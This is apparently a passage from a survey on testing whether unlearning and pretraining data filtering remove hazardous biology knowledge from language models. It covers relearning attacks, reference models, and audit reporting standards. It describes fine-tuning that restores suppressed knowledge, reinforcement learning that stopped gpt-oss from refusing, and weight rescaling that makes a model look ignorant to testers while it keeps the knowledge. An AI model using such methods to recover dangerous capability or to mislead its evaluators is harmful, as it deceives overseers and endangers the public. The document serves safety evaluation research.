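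The original model is an awkward reference because it starts at 48.2% and has to learn something new to reach the 60% target. Passing 60% therefore reflects both recovered knowledge and new learning. A never-trained model would be a better control.

Ataee and Triantafillou used a single learning rate and a fixed amount of training in their TRIAGE experiments, and claim only that the order of the models holds at that setting. That limit is reasonable, and the swap between RepNoise and SimNPO suggests that even the order may change at other settings. Xiao and colleagues instead follow the whole relearning curve, average it over several epochs to smooth out noise, and report the highest point. This avoids stopping too early or too late, but picking the highest point favours lucky runs, so the reference models need to be scored the same way.

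Another way to avoid a stopping threshold is to measure the area under the error curve. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the model's remaining error over $K$ steps of relearning:

$$\mathrm{RCD}_K=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\bigl[E(t)-E^{*}\bigr]$$

Here $E(t)$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps, and $E^{*}$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. Suppose $E^{*}$ is 10%. If a model's error goes from 80% to 40%, 20% and 10%, its delay is 70 + 30 + 10 + 0, or 110. If it goes from 80% to 70%, 50% and 10%, the delay is 170. The relearn time is three steps in both cases, so it would not distinguish them.

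With image classifiers trained on TinyImageNet, the order of the removal methods stayed largely the same across three learning rates, which is some evidence that not every ranking depends on the settings. Tran and Woo's two additions to existing removal methods generally lengthened the relearning delay in classifiers, but in an image generator, adding both to ESD shortened it from 538 to 517. They had to use a different training algorithm for the generator, and the task and model also changed, so any of these could be the cause.

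Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better, but they don't use a retrained model to show how long the delay should be. Damaged models can therefore score well, because a model that starts with a larger error usually accumulates more error. SalUn had a long delay in their tests, but when 30% of the training images were removed at random, its accuracy on the retained images was only 56.9%, compared with 93.0% after retraining. Dividing each model's delay by that of a retrained model would make the delays easier to interpret.

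### Slow relearning without forgetting

A developer can also slow relearning without removing anything. Rosati and colleagues do this deliberately with a method called SpecDef, which makes some of a model's weights much larger and adds layers that cancel the effect on its output. A model with two weights shows how this works. It calculates $a \times b \times x$, so its output is the same whether $a=b=1$, or $a=1{,}000$ and $b=0.001$. If training minimises $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, gradient descent near the solution is stable only when the learning rate is below

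$$\frac{2}{a^2+b^2}$$

This limit is 1 when $a=b=1$ and about 0.000002 when $a=1{,}000$. Any larger step overshoots, and a small enough step hardly changes the model.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to the model unlearned with ELM. Its score before training was still 20.4%, but training at any of the five learning rates made the model break down instead of recovering. SpecDef had only made the weights harder to train, but judged by relearning alone, it would seem to have erased the knowledge that ELM left behind. The researchers also prove that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore fast training, though the work required grows in proportion to the size of the model.

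Slow relearning is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than fast relearning is that it remains, provided the controls rule out new learning. If the anamnesis index is well above 1, meaning the unlearned model relearns the forget set much more slowly than the retrained model, a tester can teach both models an unrelated subject that is new to them. If the unlearned model is slow at that too, it has become hard to train in general, and its slowness on the forget set is little evidence of what it still knows.

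## Using models trained on filtered data as the safety reference

A model can relearn a subject slowly because it lacks the knowledge or because its weights are hard to train. To tell which, a tester would ideally compare it with a model known to lack the knowledge. The obvious candidate is a model whose developer filtered the dangerous material out of its training data. If the filter worked, that model never had the knowledge. For a real subject, this is as close as anyone can get to a model never trained on it, so safety researchers often treat it as the standard that unlearning should reach.

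### What a filter misses and what it removes by mistake

A developer who retrains a model leaves out the records on a list and keeps everything else. A filter has no list and instead drops documents that seem too closely related to a topic. It is meant to remove $F^{\text{full}}$ rather than $F$, but it does so imperfectly.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter in *Deep Ignorance* to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a final stage on selected texts. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to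 a small classifier, which cleared about half of them.

In tests, the blocklist flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which also appear in plenty of harmless writing. One version of the filter removed a flagged document only if the classifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being relevant. That version removed 0.94% of the main-stage documents, or about one in nine of those the blocklist had flagged.

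The main stage used about 410 million documents. If 1% of them concerned the topic, a filter that missed 2% of those would have left in about 82,000. The true number could be higher, because the blocklist had already flagged every web page in the tests, so they couldn't measure how many relevant pages lacked the listed terms.

A filtered model has still read some material about the subject, though much less, and filtering also removes some harmless biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) shows that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents reduces unwanted abilities by as much while doing less harm to wanted ones.

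A filter can also have too little effect to produce a useful reference. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of examples, one with the filter and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tasks. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% chance level, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

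Two thirds of the score above chance therefore remained after filtering. The filter may have missed some of the knowledge, or any model might reach that score by reasoning about the options. If a tester took 30.8% as the score of a model without the knowledge, an unlearned model could match it and still retain whatever the filter had missed. Further training might help show which explanation is right, but Chen and colleagues left that to future work.

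Their experience also suggests that developers can't judge a filter well before training a model on its output. Of the six classifiers they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written prompt did best on the test documents, but language models had written those documents. When the researchers combined this classifier with a smaller one to filter the real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained without any filter.

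### What the filtered models score

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered and unfiltered models have the same architecture and amount of training, so differences between them should come mostly from the data. The table shows their accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The "guessable" questions are the 405 out of 1,273 that three other language models all answered correctly from the answer choices alone.

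| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Each answer scored separately, without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Even without the guessable questions, the filtered models score 9 or 10 points above chance when the prompt includes the options, but about 25%, which is chance, when it doesn't. Chance is therefore a suitable zero point only when the prompt omits the options. On the full set, always picking the longest option scores 46%, which is better than either filtered model.

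A filter might also lower scores by removing quizzes, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents that contained no blocked terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the harder questions, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

The filtered models were most useful as a reference for Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal states on dangerous text. Models treated with it scored lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions, which suggests they had forgotten too much. But when O'Brien and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on unrelated Wikipedia text, Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't improve. The treated models must still have had the knowledge.

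The experiment has only one model per filter setting, so it provides no reference distribution. Across four combinations of weak and strong filtering, scores on the harder multiple-choice questions ranged from 34.0% to 36.8%. This range gives a rough idea of the spread, but it mixes the effect of the filter with random variation in training.

Few testers could train such a reference model themselves. One training run took about five days on 128 H100 processors, and the computing contract for all the runs cost $476,000. The filtered models also can't easily stand in for a version of a stronger model that never read about the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4% on the full set of questions, and a version of it without that reading might be better than the filtered models at working out answers.

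Large companies could make filtered versions of their own models, but they disclose little about data filtering. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

### Relearning from papers and reading from the prompt

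O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats to see how easily the models could acquire the missing knowledge. The training covered the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs changed all the weights, and the other two trained small additions to them. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods.

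The four runs took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which isn't much in absolute terms, and the researchers point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. They used a single learning rate for the reported runs, and the comparison of nine unlearned Llama models showed how much that setting can matter.

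Some of what looks like relearning may not be knowledge. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology texts that they had deliberately filled with false information, and this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better. A tester could train a model on such false texts as a control, to find out how much of a gain comes from vocabulary alone.

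The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences still worked after further training when the prompt included the abstract. A filtered model is therefore a reference for what a model knows, but not for what it can do with a search engine. However, someone with a search engine can find the same papers without the model's help.

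Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to further training than its unfiltered counterpart, and prompts with examples of harmful answers worked better on it than on the unfiltered model. They suggest a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. If so, a filtered model is a poor reference for claims about how a model behaves.

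### A model that copies the filtered model's answers

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests whether an unlearned model that gave exactly the same answers as a filtered one would also relearn as slowly. In one experiment, the original model had 100 million parameters and had learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The ideal, or "oracle", model had learned only from the English. In another experiment, the original had learned all four arithmetic operations, and the oracle had learned only addition and subtraction.

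The researchers trained the original model to copy the oracle's output until the difference was close to zero. They trained a second model the same way, but from random weights. Then they trained both models and the oracle for 500 steps on Korean, or on multiplication and division, at several learning rates. The model that started from the original weights relearned much faster than the oracle, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle.

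The constructed model with zero weights had shown that a model can retain old knowledge even when its outputs match those of a model without it. The same thing happened here in ordinary training. Comparison with the filtered model revealed this, because the filtered model gave the same outputs but relearned more slowly.

Training a copy from scratch is expensive, so the paper proposes a compromise called UNDO. It partly randomises an unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by training the model to copy its own earlier output. The filtered model supplies one end of the scale for measuring success. If $P$ is a model's score on the unwanted skill after relearning,

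$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Suppose relearning brings an ordinary unlearned model to 60%, the UNDO model to 30% and a model trained on filtered data to 20%. UNDO's robustness is then 0.75, because it closes 30 of the 40 percentage points between the ordinary unlearned model and the filtered one. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train one.

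The results on WMDP were less clear. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B slower to relearn, but the model scored 4.88% lower on general knowledge, and other methods had similar trade-offs. The researchers suspect that they trained it too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its original training. They also had no filtered version of Gemma to compare with, so these results show an improvement over other methods but not how close UNDO came to producing a model that had never learned the material.

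### Changing the speed without changing the answers

Rosati and colleagues had used SpecDef to slow a model's training without changing its output. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues applied this idea to the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rescaled some of the weights in the strongly filtered model to make it learn faster, and some in the unfiltered model to make it learn more slowly. Neither change needed data or training, and both models gave the same answers as before.

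They then trained each version on 1,172 of WMDP's biology questions, once through, in 293 updates. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on 100 held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
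| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, the faster filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one, and the slower unfiltered model took longer than the filtered model to reach 60%. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for such rescaling. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they write that a lack of information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning and that filtering may still be useful.

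The evidence better supports the cautious version. The models matched at 69% on questions whose answers they had just been taught. On held-out questions, rescaling closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap, or about 60%. With 100 held-out questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the remaining 6 points could be chance or a real advantage for the unfiltered model. The questions also included the guessable ones, and the filtered model's 45.3% is about what it could get by learning to pick the longest option.

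The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered model to make it relearn faster but didn't do the same to the unfiltered one. An attacker who could rescale one model could rescale the other, so a fair test would compare the fastest-relearning version of each. They argue that a guarantee of slow relearning has to hold for the fastest version an attacker can reach. By that standard, their experiment doesn't show how much of an advantage filtering gives.

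The new experiment also included only one kind of attack, using plain gradient descent, one learning rate and quiz questions. O'Brien and colleagues had used 305 million tokens of scientific text, so the new experiment doesn't repeat theirs, and a longer attack could give a different result. O'Brien and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply yet.

The evidence from the slowed unfiltered model is harder to dispute. The model was trained on all the dangerous material, yet a tester who saw only its learning curve could have mistaken it for a filtered model.

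### Why ignorance and slow relearning can come apart

What a model knows depends on its weights as they are now, while its relearning speed depends on how its output changes when the weights move. Suppose multiplying the weights $\theta$ by an invertible matrix $A$ leaves every output the same. Training the rescaled model by gradient descent is then equivalent to training the old one with the update

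$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(A^{\top}A)^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ the error. If $A$ doubles one weight and halves another, the first learns at a quarter of the old rate and the second at four times the old rate. The model's answers before training are unchanged, and so is the mutual information between those answers and any secret.

Rosati and colleagues give an extreme example of a model that is ignorant but learns at once. The input $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is $X$ itself. The model outputs $aX$ and starts with $a=0$, so its output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The error is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, so one gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1 and makes every answer correct. One step is enough because the input already contains exactly the feature the model needs. Similarly, a filtered model that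 knows general biology may need only a little more training to learn something dangerous.

Conversely, a model can retain a secret yet relearn it no faster than a model that never saw it. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and train once on a secret answer, either 1 or −1, then many times on harmless examples whose answer is 0. Each harmless step shrinks the weight, but anyone who reads its sign can still recover the secret. With a learning rate of 0.1 throughout, relearning the secret until the squared error (halved, as above) is down to 0.01 takes 18 steps if the secret came last in the original training. If 50 harmless steps followed it, relearning takes 19 steps, the same as for a model that never saw the secret.

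In a small experiment from the same paper, rescaling an unlearned model reversed the result of comparing it with a never-taught model. The researchers taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to recognise two categories of news, then trained it to lose that ability. It needed 252 updates on average to relearn the categories, while a copy that had never been taught them needed 75. This gives an anamnesis index of 3.4, which looks like thorough forgetting. The researchers then rescaled one of the unlearned models without changing its output. Its relearning time fell from 280 updates to 25 and its index from 3.7 to 0.3, which would suggest that much of the knowledge had survived.

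The researchers made the rescaled comparison only once and didn't rescale the never-taught copy. That copy wasn't an ideal control either, because it was much worse at the categories both models should have known (34% accuracy against 96%). Still, a more than tenfold change with no change in output is too large to ignore. A tester who reports an index should also report which rescalings and training settings they tried on both models.

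### Judging a filtered model that relearns slowly

Relearning speed can mislead even when nobody has rescaled the weights. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data for models with up to about a billion parameters. For some of the models, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then trained all the models on medical papers from PubMed until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did, using the learning rate and schedule that got each model there fastest. The table shows how much text the largest models needed.

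| Model | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtered by document | 0.10 million |
| Filtered by document, then treated with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtered by token | 0.23 million |
| Filtered by document and trained against medical text | 2.09 million |

The model trained against medical text needed 20 times as much training to learn medicine as the model trained only on filtered data. This gap is better explained by training against the documents making medicine harder to learn than by that model having less medical knowledge than one never trained on them. Slow relearning is therefore not a reliable measure of missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model of each kind and size, and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the factor of 20 may not carry over to other subjects.

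The filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to 305 million. The models, subjects and measures of catching up all differed. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how such papers are written, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts.

Protein models trained on filtered data can also learn what was filtered out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though larger models needed more compute. Any working model can learn a new subject, so this recovery doesn't mean the filter failed.

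If a filtered model relearns more slowly than an unlearned one under the same well-tuned attacks, that is good evidence that the filtered model is harder to misuse in those ways. It doesn't prove that the model was never trained on the material, or that a different attack would take as long. The main evidence that a filtered model lacks the knowledge is the record of its training data, including how much the filter missed. A tester who wants to use a filtered model as a reference should ask for that record before looking at any relearning curve.

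## From measurements to a safety claim: one model judged against three references

Suppose a developer has removed a list of documents about a dangerous subject from a model and wants to publish the weights. A tester must check whether the removal worked. This audit and its numbers are invented.

The tester compares the unlearned model with three references: the original model, a model retrained without the listed documents, and a never-trained model. The never-trained model follows the original recipe, but its developer filtered the whole subject out of the data. The tester gives each model a four-choice test, applies the same brief fine-tuning on other facts about the subject, and repeats the test. The fine-tuning data contain none of the tested answers.

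| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% | 1 |
| Unlearned | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| Retrained | 45% | 58% | 13 |
| Never-trained | 33% | 42% | 9 |

Repeating the work with new random seeds can change any score by up to 3 points in either direction. Two scores can therefore differ by 6 points by chance alone, and two gains, which involve four scores, can differ by 12.

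### Which claim each figure supports

The original model scored 45 points above chance, and the removal took away 40 of them, or 89%. This supports the claim that the model now discloses less, since it gives far fewer right answers to these questions in this format. Fine-tuning then restored 30 of the 40 lost points, or 75%, so anyone who downloads the weights can reverse most of the drop. Some of the gain may be new learning, though, since the never-trained model also gained 9 points.

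After fine-tuning, the unlearned model scores within 2 points of the retrained one, so someone who fine-tunes it gets about as many right answers as they would if the developer had retrained without the listed documents. This is a limited pass on data deletion. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model scored 15 points below the retrained model, which is too large a gap to be luck, so it fails the strict standard of Yoon and colleagues. It seems to have been suppressing knowledge that the retained documents also contain.

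The average could also hide a failure. Suppose half of the questions can be answered only from the listed documents, and the retrained model, which averages 58%, scores 42% on that half and 74% on the other. An unlearned model that scored 56% and 64% would still average 60%, but it would be 14 points above the retrained model on the questions that matter for deletion. A tester who knows which documents support which answers should report the two halves separately.

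The unlearned model looks ignorant at first, scoring 30% against the never-trained model's 33%. After fine-tuning, it scores 18 points higher than the never-trained model, and because it started 3 points lower, it has gained 21 points more. Since both models had the same fine-tuning, the larger gain is evidence that the unlearned model already held knowledge of the subject. The 18-point difference is a better guide to the danger, because an attacker cares about how much the model ends up knowing.

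| Claim | Figures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers fewer of these questions when asked | 30%, original 70% | Pass |
| After fine-tuning, the model knows no more than if the developer had retrained it | 60%, retrained 58% | Pass on average |
| The model behaves like a retrained one | 30%, retrained 45%, both before fine-tuning | Fail |
| The model no longer knows the subject | 60%, never-trained 42%, both after fine-tuning | Fail |

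The model can pass the deletion test and still fail the safety test because the retained documents also cover the subject. The retrained model ends 16 points above the never-trained one, so perfectly deleting the listed documents would still have left 16 points of the 18-point excess. A better deletion method would therefore hardly help, and the developer would have to find the other documents that cover the subject or keep the weights private.

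Whether a model is judged harmful depends on a separately chosen limit. If biosecurity experts had set a limit of 50% for the score after this fine-tuning, the unlearned model would fail and the never-trained model would pass. With a limit of 35%, both would fail.

### Comparing a release with models people can already download

Developers who publish weights often ask how much their model would add to what is already available. Suppose the best model that anyone can download scores 52% on the test before the same fine-tuning and 63% after it. The unlearned model's 60% should be compared with 63%, because an attacker could fine-tune the other model too. The release therefore adds nothing on this test, although a comparison with 52% would make it look like an 8-point advance for attackers.

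The result shows that withholding the weights would deny an attacker little, not that the model has lost the knowledge. That may be a good reason to publish them, but it would be a poor one if the available models were already dangerous, because two dangerous models may be easier to obtain and use than one. Also, if every developer may exceed the best available model by 3 points, ten releases in a row could raise the best available score by 30 points without any of them failing the test.

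OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out two questions about the larger model. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach "High" capability under OpenAI's safety framework, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

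In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars who still couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen kinds of answers, to stop gpt-oss from refusing dangerous requests. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to solve expert problems, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges. They then compared the results with several references.

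| Reference | What the comparison tests | Result for gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High | Whether gpt-oss reaches the limit | One point better on one of four in-house biology tests and worse on the other three; no better on any cybersecurity test |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all open-weight | What the release adds | Close to the best of them on most of the in-house biology tests, clearly better on one |
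| Human experts | Whether gpt-oss works at expert level | Better on long written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols |
| OpenAI o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability | Whether using less biology data lowered its biology scores | No substantial effect |

On four further biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High and did not significantly advance the frontier, though Wallace and colleagues accept that it may add a little biological capability.

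The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High. In the comparison with open models, Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This bias made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the finding that it added little. It also means that the 3-to-5-point lead over DeepSeek may be partly an artefact.

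OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they were released partway through the work. A safety claim based on such comparisons can therefore change within weeks, even if the model stays the same.

The o4-mini comparison is the most relevant to missing knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. It had not reduced o4-mini's biology data in this way, yet the two models did about equally well on biology once both had been trained not to refuse. But o4-mini is a different model, not a version of gpt-oss trained on more biology, so a small effect of the data reduction could have gone unnoticed. Wallace and colleagues also never trained gpt-oss on the documents the filter had removed, and they say doing so might raise its capabilities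 further. Their study is good evidence about one expensive attack but weak evidence about whether the filtered knowledge was absent or how quickly it would return.

### What release documents claimed in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that Inkling poses no risk of "material uplift" beyond what open-weight models already provide. It does not claim that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. Testers examined versions with refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The card's published scores cover only general abilities and refusals, so readers can't check how Inkling compared with other open models on weapons or hacking knowledge.

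Thinking Machines Lab explained its reasoning two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company says that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient" for a model. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It describes removing dangerous knowledge as an open research question, partly because a capable model might work out what a filter had removed.

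The models available for comparison had also improved since gpt-oss was released. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% without tools in August 2025. The Inkling card lists 91.1% for Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model. GPQA Diamond tests general science, not dangerous skills, and the test conditions may have differed. But if dangerous abilities rose similarly, a model that would have failed the comparison in 2025 could pass it a year later.

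Developers of biological models have come closer to claiming that a model lacks certain knowledge. AISI notes that some have cited data filtering to justify publishing weights. For example, the developers of Evo 2, an open DNA model described in *Nature* in 2026, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. According to ScienceBlog, they then confirmed that the model did no better than chance on certain tasks involving those viruses. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* adds that prompts for viruses that infect humans produced only random DNA.

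The reference here was chance level. A score at chance is good evidence that Evo 2 couldn't do those tasks as released, but it doesn't show how easily someone could teach it to do them. Wei, Siegel and Henderson warn in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that filtered knowledge may return easily or may never have been entirely absent. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by training it on the excluded genomes. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so we can't tell how much of the lost ability came back.

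That study did have unfiltered versions of its protein models for comparison. Filtering significantly worsened predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins only in the two largest sizes, with 650 million and 3 billion parameters, so a low score from a smaller filtered model would have been poor evidence that the filter had worked. The researchers also estimated that bringing the largest filtered model up to the level of its unfiltered version at predicting viral sequences cost about $47 to $79 in computing.

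The unfiltered twin needs the same fine-tuning as the filtered model. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins, the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But fine-tuning on the same data also improved the unfiltered model, leaving its correlation 0.091 higher than the filtered model's. Fine-tuning both models therefore narrowed the gap between them by only about a fifth. The researchers trained just one model of each kind, so these figures don't show how much the results vary between random seeds.

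### How each baseline can mislead

A reference can make a removal look better than it was or worse than it was, and usually for different reasons.

| Baseline | Falsely reassures when | Falsely alarms when |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | The model knows the answers but avoids or fails to show them | An ignorant model can rule out some wrong options |
| Original model | The removal damaged the model, so its score fell and doesn't recover | The fine-tuning teaches new facts, which look like recovered ones |
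| Retrained model | The retained data teach the same dangerous subject | The goal is safety, and the unlearned model scores lower than retraining would |
| Never-trained model | The filter missed some material, so the reference knows the subject too | The reference is smaller or had less training, so it scores lower for other reasons |
| Models already available | They are already dangerous, or many small increases add up | They had less fine-tuning or fewer tools than the new model |
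| Fixed limit on harm | The test leaves out a harmful ability, or the tester's attack is too weak | The test rewards textbook knowledge that gives an attacker little help |

Using several baselines helps only if their errors differ. In the invented audit, the unlearned model matches the retrained model, but comparing it with the never-trained model reveals a problem. If the filter had missed half of the dangerous documents, the never-trained model might have scored 55% after fine-tuning, and the unlearned model would have passed both comparisons.

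### What a report has to state

Yoon and colleagues ask anyone who claims a model has unlearned something to name a reference model and explain where it came from. Thaker and colleagues found that most papers on unlearning also leave out what kind of attacker their claim covers. They therefore assumed the mildest one, a person asking ordinary questions on the topic, and still recovered supposedly forgotten information. Questions that combined forgotten and retained material worked especially well.

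For a safety claim, a report should state at least the following:

- the claim, including who should be unable to do what, and with what access to the model
- every reference model, with its training data, its recipe and any known differences from the original
- the number of seeds for each kind of model, and the spread of their scores
- the test budget: the questions and answer formats, the fine-tuning data, the learning rates, the number of steps and the cost
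- the retained abilities of every model, before and after fine-tuning
- the rule for reaching a verdict, fixed before the tester sees any scores

A claim that a model resists fine-tuning needs to state the budget in this much detail because results can change with the task, as Feng and colleagues found, or with how an attacker prepares the weights, as Rosati and colleagues found with the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues.

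Retained abilities also need a reference, since even retraining can make a model lose some general knowledge. The invented audit has no scores for retained abilities, so it can't show whether the unlearned model's low starting score came from suppression alone or partly from damage.

The tester in the audit could have reached either verdict by choosing the rule after seeing the results. The model passes if its score after fine-tuning can be up to 6 points above the retrained model's, since it is 2 points above. It fails by 12 points if the same allowance is applied to the never-trained model's score. The second rule is the right one because the developer's claim was about a dangerous subject, and the tester should have written it down before running the test.
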